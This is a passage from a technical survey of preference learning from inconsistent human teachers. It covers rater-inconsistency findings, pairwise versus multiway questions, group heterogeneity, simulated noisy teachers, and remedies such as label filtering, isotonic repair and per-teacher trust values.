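In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgements used to train language models don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for people who had unknowingly judged nearly the same thing twice. In one public dataset, PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to measure how similar the texts were, and counted a person's ratings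 of two similar texts as inconsistent if they were 15 or more points apart.

By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical questions but only 65 also had identical answers, and a person may have good reason to rate different answers differently. The typical rater's 56% is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It may come from a larger, looser collection of almost 44,000 pairs, for which an appendix gives a similar figure of 55%. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs.

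The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller set of 44 PRISM cases. In each, the same person twice rated the same answer by the same model to the same question, and the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, or 35 on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion to report | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
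| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by judgement. They classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that such content might involve. That is reasonable, but it means the link they report between a case's content and its type is partly a result of how they sorted the cases.

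These types of inconsistency would affect a learner differently. Ratings of a greeting are close to pure noise. The Kanye West answer could seem balanced or evasive, so its two ratings may each reflect a real consideration, and their average isn't meaningless. A learner that treats every rating alike can't tell these cases apart.

Three of the seven pairs in PluriHarms made essentially the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 observations, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. If many people react to technical language in the same way, a learner will treat that language as part of the concept. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent,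 and with only three such pairs, the percentages may not hold for other topics.

Neither dataset measures slow drift directly. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. This is better evidence that people lacked opinions than that they changed them. If a teacher's concept did change, the learner would be left with a mix of two concepts. For example, if a teacher calls anything within 30 cm "too close" in the morning but only anything within 20 cm in the afternoon, positions between 20 and 30 cm get both labels, and the learned boundary can end up anywhere in that range.

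### When the inconsistent raters are also the lenient ones

Random errors in PluriHarms seem to shift the average, so they matter more than errors that leave it unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A value near 1 means the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

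The more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Counting all raters equally therefore produces lower harm ratings than the most consistent raters gave.

Requests within a theme aren't equally harmful, though, so someone who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one also gets a high value on this measure. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been making finer distinctions, in which case their lower ratings would be a considered view.

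To test whether raters' inconsistency affects decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. They compared votes by all raters with votes by the more consistent half and by the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but this figure seems to combine both tests. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did, and those 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts also change by chance when panels are small, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

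Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person and wasn't confined to a few careless people. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation.

### Are comparisons steadier than ratings?

All of these figures come from numerical ratings, but comparisons remove some sources of error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. The scores differ, but the order is the same. A comparison also cancels anything that shifts both judgements equally, such as a generous mood. In robotics, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues say in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) that people can reliably compare two movements but often struggle to demonstrate what they want.

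These claims are arguments and assumptions, and none is based on measurements of the same people giving both kinds of answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, but they also cite a well-known finding from the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher. This shows that the two methods can disagree, but not which one is right.

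Comparisons wouldn't fix every type in the table either. Someone with no opinion about one greeting probably has no preference between two, so a forced choice between them would be random. Misreading an answer can reverse a choice as easily as it can distort a rating. In the odd-one-out task with photographs, which involves only comparisons, people's inconsistency limited any model to about 67% accuracy.

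### Two groups that look like no preference at all

When several people teach the same learner, their combined answers can be inconsistent even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the households that own a robot want it to carry cups high, and the other half want it to carry them low. Let the possible heights be 0, 1 and 2, with a weight of 2 on height in the first group and −2 in the second. If the robot's maker asks each household one question, the answers split evenly for every pair of heights, because the two groups' preferences cancel out. Households with no preference would produce the same results.

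*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this kind of mirror image to prove that one pairwise answer per person cannot, in general, reveal the separate preferences in a group, no matter how many people answer.

Asking each household to pick its favourite of all three heights does separate the cases:

| Households | Choose 0 | Choose 1 | Choose 2 |
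|---|---|---|---|
| Half want high, half want low | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| No preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Both groups avoid the middle height, but a pairwise question can't show this. When a household picks 0 over 1, its choice doesn't show what it thinks of 2. A three-way choice gives two comparisons by the same household, and linking them reveals the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. With enough people, the favourite out of three determines how preferences are distributed, provided the options vary enough and people's tastes don't affect which options they see.

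Pairwise questions can work if each person answers many of them, but more features require more answers per person. They can also work under stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues proved that if there are exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, pairwise percentages for five or more items almost always determine both groups' scores. Four items are too few because they give only six percentages for seven unknowns: three relative scores for each group and the groups' relative size. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns. The mirror-image households are an exception to this result. The proof also assumes that the percentages are known exactly.

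Ranking three options isn't always enough for a guarantee. Myers and colleagues study a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, and the others are for cooked meals and toys, so people reasonably disagree about where the banana should go. When people rank $K$ paths, the paper's theorem covers up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups. Ranking six paths is therefore enough for two groups, and ranking eight is enough for six groups. Shorter rankings may also work, because the theorem only gives a sufficient number.

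Chidambaram and colleagues tested simulated users with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user answered a single question about which phrase suited them, and the program sorted the answers into groups and trained a language model for each group. When users chose between two phrases, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted its preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. With three phrases, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the remaining personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the personalities labelled reached between 71% and 77%, so the extra option closed only a small part of the gap.

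### Whose preferences win

Most training methods fit one score to everybody's answers without looking for groups. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO then ranks options by Borda count, meaning how often each one beats the others, rather than by the average of what people want. The same applies to reward models.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a quick path by 2 points and 40% prefer a slow one by 5. The slow path is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 points. But the quick path wins 53% of the comparisons, because the first group chooses it 88% of the time and the second almost never does. If the second group cared twice as much, the result would still be 53%, because they already choose the slow path almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which pooling everyone's answers gives weak preferences too much influence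 and strong ones too little.

It is debatable whether the 5 points should count for more. In the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap means only that a person answers very predictably, so someone who cares deeply but is torn would appear to have a weak preference.

### What a 70% majority can mean

Suppose 70% of answers favour A over B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices alone cannot show whether the other 30% are slips, a lasting minority or people with no preference. Three very different groups give the same result:

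| The group | A person's two answers differ | Two people's answers differ | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and guess | 30% | 42% | 60% |

Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from wavering. A larger difference between the first two columns means more lasting disagreement between people. But people who contradict themselves 30% of the time could have weak preferences or none, and only giving them the option to decline can show which. The theory treats a person's repeated answers as independent, so someone who remembers their first answer and sticks to it would look more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on artificial data they generated from the same model.

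### Simulated teachers with one flaw each

Because real people have several flaws at once, researchers often test learners on simulated teachers. The standard set comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot using the true reward, with one change from a perfect teacher:

- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it often errs when the clips are close.
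- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 90% as much as the next one, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- The undecided teacher calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.

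The researchers tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often poorly with the mistaken and random ones. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect teacher always names a winner, even when the difference is negligible, which may push the learner to separate clips that are practically the same.

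The poor results with only 10% mistakes are surprising, since about 1.6 times as many answers should compensate for random mistakes at that rate. That estimate assumes that the learner averages over many answers to similar questions. These learners had a limited number of answers, and a flexible neural network can fit a wrong answer instead of averaging it away. Early errors can also affect what the teacher sees later, because the robot practises on the flawed reward and its new behaviour supplies the next clips to compare. The paper doesn't test these explanations, but it reports that a common remedy, training on softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones, didn't help.

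Noise did less harm in a later study. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) added B-Pref's noise to the answers of 12 or 100 simulated users who wanted robots to run or hop in different ways. With the standard method of training on each user's reward model, average satisfaction fell in five of eight settings and rose in three, changing by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they first trained every reward model until it predicted at least 90% of the user's true preferences. Their results therefore show that the remaining noise matters little once a learner has mostly overcome it, but not how many extra answers the learner needs to get there.

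### Equally flawed demonstrations

None of these tests gave the learner demonstrations with the same flaws. In the grid worlds of Brown, Coleman and colleagues, the experiment compared random runs, which were poor demonstrations, with a perfect ranking of those runs.

The standard models allow a rough calculation for equally careless teachers. Let the same number $\beta$ multiply the reward when a person demonstrates and when they compare, so that a low $\beta$ means nearly random choices in both. If there are $n$ possible paths and $\beta$ is very low, comparing two randomly chosen paths gives on average

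$$\frac{n}{2(n-1)}$$

times as much information about the weights as one demonstration. For the owner who could carry a cup along four paths, that is two thirds, so a demonstration is worth 1.5 random comparisons. With a flawless owner, one demonstration was worth 2.3 comparisons that each halved the possibilities. Carelessness therefore reduces the advantage of demonstrations without removing it. Comparing paths B and C, the most revealing pair, is worth nearly two careless demonstrations.

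People are probably less consistent when demonstrating than when comparing, because guiding a robot's arm takes more skill than watching two recordings. The information in an answer grows with the square of $\beta$. If a person's $\beta$ is half as large for demonstrations as for comparisons, a demonstration carries only a quarter of the information it would if the two were equal, and even a random comparison carries more. When there are many paths, random comparisons become more informative than demonstrations once their $\beta$ is about 1.4 times as large. The calculation covers only random errors. A person who always holds the cup level out of habit may mislead the robot with every demonstration, yet have no trouble saying that a tilted cup would have been fine.

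## How can learning be protected against inconsistent teachers?

A designer can ask questions that people find easier to answer consistently, clean up the answers afterwards, or train a learner that expects some answers to be wrong. These remedies work best against random mistakes. They help less when teachers are each consistent but disagree with each other, and some of them make that problem worse.

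### Asking better questions

A forced choice makes people guess when they have no preference. In the earlier group, where 40% always chose path A and 60% had no preference, A got about 70% of the votes, but the guesses added a lot of random variation. If people can answer "no difference" and the learner counts this as half a vote for each path, A's average share is still 70%. The variance of a single answer falls from 0.21 to 0.06, so the learner needs less than a third as many answers for the same precision. If the learner discards these answers, A wins every remaining vote, so a mild average preference looks overwhelming.

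When a teacher answers "cannot tell", the learner should leave the pair out instead of giving both answers the same score. A person who can't judge two answers about chemistry, for example, hasn't found them equally good. The simulated users in Kim and Choi's study could likewise skip a question or call two clips equal.

In *CLARIFY* (2025), however, a standard learner did worse when a simulated teacher skipped unclear pairs. The paper's method looks for clearer pairs to show the teacher. With 100 questions and a skip rate of 0.5, it scored 59.5 on a robot dial-turning task, compared with 49.5 for the standard learner. On a sweeping task, the scores were 54.0 and 49.7, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

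Repeating some questions lets the designer estimate how often a teacher slips. If a teacher reverses a fraction $e$ of answers at random, two answers to the same easy question will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. A teacher who gives different answers to 18 of 100 repeated questions therefore has a slip rate of about 10%, although with so few repeats anything from 6% to 15% is plausible. The repeated questions need an obvious winner, because even a careful teacher gives inconsistent answers when the options are close.

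Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some questions and shuffling the order of the options to see whether either changes the answers. They think a small set of such checks could be useful, but leave open how small it can be. Repeating a question won't show whether people understand it differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can answer consistently. To detect this, a designer has to compare how different groups respond to the same items, or ask people what they meant.

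### Choosing pairs worth asking about

A program can also avoid wasting questions on close calls. Suppose a robot has two candidate rewards that are equally likely to be right. For two nearly identical paths, both rewards predict a 50% chance that the teacher will pick the first. For another pair, one reward predicts 90% and the other 10%. The overall prediction is 50% in both cases, so a program that looks only for unpredictable answers treats the pairs alike. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot had the right reward:

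$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first pair is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the second 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applied this measure to rewards learned by neural networks. The method keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over a network's parameters, lets them vary in only 200 directions, and updates the distribution after every answer. Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. For each task, a simulated teacher answered 60 questions and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

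The method predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods and ran much faster. The questions it chose were not significantly better than random ones (p = 0.077), although choosing questions helped three of the other methods. The researchers also had to tune how much influence each answer had. When an answer's influence was too large, predictions improved over the first few questions and then got steadily worse.

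The results were much poorer with crowdsourced labels from real people. Across the same 12 tasks, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labels came from people with different preferences, while their method was designed for a single teacher. They did not test this explanation. All five methods fitted one reward to everybody's answers. Some of the competing methods aren't limited to a single bell curve and also failed, so a more flexible distribution may not be enough.

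Choosing each question based on earlier answers also lets mistakes spread. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot updated its estimate after each of ten answers per task, so an early mistake could affect which paths it showed next.

### Filtering and reversing labels

Developers using existing datasets can't change the questions, but they can look for labels that seem wrong. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of chatbot answers from public sources and kept 26 million.

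Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, first used search engines and language models to check a small share of the pairs, and discarded those they couldn't decide on. Language models then labelled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and selected similar pairs for the next round of labelling. They repeated this eight times.

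The last and largest stage was automated. The researchers trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a label if this model agreed with it and either the first reward model or the language models did too. For an experimental version, they also reversed labels that the filter had rejected and added those pairs to the training data.

To compare ways of labelling, they relabelled the human-checked pairs and measured agreement with the original labels.

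| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The examples in the last row came from the same collection as the labels used to judge the result, so some of the improvement may come from matching this team's standards, especially on subjective questions. In a separate check of the automatic stage, people agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When the researchers filtered with two older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

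Filtering also improved the reward models trained on the data. After eight rounds with an early version of the dataset, the average test score was 72.2 with the original labels, 79.0 with filtered ones and 83.0 when the reversed pairs were included. Filtering without human guidance reached only 74.2, so the human labels were important. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes, and the whole effort lasted about nine months.

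This kind of filter also removes cycles, whether or not they were mistakes, because it keeps only labels that fit a single score for each answer. Deleting or reversing one of the three firm preferences in the earlier coffee-cup cycle would make the data more consistent but less faithful to the person.

### Repairing scores that contradict comparisons

When a teacher has given both scores and comparisons, a program can use one to correct the other. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to score videos of robots from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. The model also scored and compared answers to questions about the videos. In about 20% of the pairs, the winner of the comparison had the lower score.

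Their method assumes that the comparisons are right. It arranges the items from worst to best and looks for new scores $s'$ that change the original scores $s$ as little as possible without ever falling along the way:

$$\min_{s'} \sum_i (s'_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad s'_1 \leq s'_2 \leq \dots \leq s'_m.$$

This is called isotonic regression, and a simple procedure solves it. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the program replaces both with their average, then checks whether the average causes a new conflict. Suppose a teacher's comparisons rank four coffee deliveries from A, the worst, to D, the best.

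| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average B and C | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A is now too high, so average A, B and C | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The scores no longer contradict any comparison, but three deliveries that the teacher had ranked are now tied. If the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the repair reduces the total squared error from 12 to 5. If the original scores were right and the comparisons wrong, the repair raises the error from 0 to 5. Wang and colleagues proved that if the order is correct, the repaired scores, before rounding, are never farther overall from the true scores than the originals were.

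Some evidence supports trusting the order. In a test on 1,000 examples, each model's comparisons agreed better with human judgements than its scores did. For the researchers' own model, the correlation was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores.

The practical benefit was modest. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the original labels had an overall result of 77.1, and its scores and comparisons agreed 64.8% of the time. With the repaired data, these figures rose to 78.0 and 71.9%, but the second model also went through reinforcement learning on the repaired scores. Without this step, its overall result was 76.6, slightly worse than with the original labels, so the repair may not account for all of the improvement.

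The method also needs comparisons that form a valid order. Fewer than 1% of groups contained cycles, partly because each group had at most three items, and larger groups would probably contain more. Experts relabelled the cycles, but training on the corrected comparisons did not improve the results.

### Assuming that some labels are reversed

A learner can also allow for mistakes without finding them. If teachers reverse a fraction $e$ of their answers, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

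$$P(a \succ b) = (1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$. This limits the harm a single slip can do. Under the ordinary loss, an answer that contradicts a gap of 10 adds 10 to the loss. With an assumed slip rate of 10%, it can add at most 2.3, so training has less reason to distort the scores to fit it.

The learner's assumed slip rate has to be about right. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 3 and a slip rate of 20%, the better case won 77% of the time. A learner that assumes 20% recovers the gap of 3, but one that assumes 10% estimates 1.7. One that assumes 25% can't fit the result with any gap, because with that many slips the better case would win at most 75% of the time. Asking the teacher the same question more than once is one way to estimate the rate.

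*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes robust DPO as direct preference optimization with a correction for randomly reversed labels. A single reversal rate cannot correct a bias that teachers share, such as a general preference for longer answers, because the biased labels do not look reversed.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

Teachers also differ in how reliable they are. Hosseini and colleagues give each teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which the program learns together with the reward:

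$$P_k(a \succ b) = \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta).$$

A positive $\alpha_k$ means the teacher tends to choose the better path, zero means the answers are random, and a negative value means the teacher tends to choose the worse one. Because $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, a teacher with a negative value is as informative as one with a positive value of the same size. For example, if $\Delta = 1$ and $\alpha_k = -1$, the teacher picks the better path only 27% of the time, so reversing the answers makes them right 73% of the time.

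During training, each answer changes the trust value in proportion to

$$\big(y - \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)\big)\,\Delta,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Starting from a trust value of zero, with $\Delta = 2$, choosing the better path contributes +1 and choosing the worse one −1. The average is +0.6 for a teacher who is right 80% of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −0.6 for one who is right 20% of the time.

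This assumes the learned reward already has the right sign. Only the product $\alpha_k\Delta$ affects the predictions, so flipping the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose three teachers prefer paths far from the laptop and one prefers paths close to it. Their answers fit equally well whether far is better and the fourth teacher is reversed, or close is better and the first three are reversed. Collecting more answers of the same kind can't settle which is true.

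Hosseini and colleagues started with equal trust in every teacher and a reward of zero for every path. The first training step then works like a majority vote, and the trust values separate afterwards. They compared this with a large random starting reward in 200 runs for each group of simulated teachers. The table shows how often the method learned the right direction.

| Teachers | Start at zero | Large random start |
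|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When most of the informative teachers are wrong, nothing in the method identifies the correct direction, and starting at zero guarantees the wrong one in this test. The correct direction has to be determined from outside information. Because only one sign is missing, a single comparison with a known answer or one teacher whom the designer has good reason to trust would be enough in principle. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such information to future work.

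The method worked well on simulated robots when most teachers were reliable. In a task where an arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four teachers always gave reversed preferences. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it learned from the true reward. A standard method that treated all teachers as equally reliable hardly ever succeeded, and a method that filters suspicious answers succeeded about half as often as the new method.

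A teacher who consistently gave reversed answers was often more useful than one who guessed. On a walking task with two reliable teachers and two who guessed, having the fifth teacher reverse answers instead of guessing raised the score from 263 to 533 after 500 comparisons. The same change helped in three of four such groups. But a teacher who reversed answers only some of the time received a trust value near or slightly above zero. A single trust value per teacher also can't represent someone who judges speed well but distance badly.

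### When disagreement is not an error

Filtering out or inverting unusual answers is risky when those answers express a real preference. Suppose 70% of households want a robot to carry cups high and 30% want it to carry them low. A learner that uses every answer estimates a gap of 0.85 in favour of high. If a filter removes the labels that disagree with the majority, the answers look unanimous and the estimated gap grows without limit. Reversing those labels is worse, because the households that want cups carried low then count as evidence for carrying them high. Trust values can have the same effect, because a negative value could mean either a faulty teacher or one with the opposite taste.

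In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious features, such as text format. Stating which preference each pair represents helped avoid this problem, though they describe the result as preliminary. They also question whether a single reward model can capture the full range of human preferences.

A safer filter would compare each person's answers with their own earlier answers rather than with the majority's. A household that gives the same unusual answer every time probably means it, and its answers could be used to train a separate reward. Even this filter isn't neutral, because in Ghafouri and colleagues' data the more consistent raters also judged requests more harshly.

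### Is having no preference a kind of noise?

Researchers disagree about how much improved noise models can help. One view, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe in order to dispute it, is that the right tools already exist. A model can estimate how reliable each teacher is and how noisy the answers to each question are. It can then give one person's contradictory ratings of a greeting so little weight that they are nearly discarded.

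Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach for weak preferences. They consider it defensible to train on a mild preference for A if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They object when the person has no preference, and think those answers should be left out. They also object when the answers depend on wording or the order of the options, and in that case they recommend better questions.

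The objection that people may have no preference matters because the learner produces a score anyway. If 100 people guess between two options, they will split at least 58 to 42, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns a 58 to 42 split into a score gap of 0.32, and a robot will then pursue a difference that nobody cares about. Still, this error shrinks as more people answer, so a noise model can cope with pure guessing given enough data.

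Wording effects are harder to dismiss because collecting more answers to the same wording only makes the effect look more certain. A richer noise model could treat wording as a separate influence, but estimating that influence requires asking the same question in different words, which is the kind of check that critics of these models recommend.

### Traces and edits

These results may not carry over to feature traces, because the experiments with trust values, question selection and Skywork's filter all used preference pairs, and the isotonic method used scores together with pairs. In the earlier example, a drifting hand put up to 37% of a trace's pairs in the wrong order. A learner that assumes random reversals would limit the influence of each wrong pair, but the errors would still reinforce one another. Giving each trace its own trust value wouldn't remove them either, since most of the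 pairs are right and the trace deserves some trust. Isotonic repair would enforce the recorded order, including the errors.

The evidence is more direct for edits. In *Truth or Twist?*, more accurate checking of the edits was associated with better classifiers. Such checks don't help when all the editors leave the same relevant feature unchanged.

With a trace, the teacher can at least inspect the learned feature, as Bobu and colleagues suggested. If closeness to the laptop appears reversed along some stretch, the teacher might notice this more easily in the learned feature than in their own hand movement.
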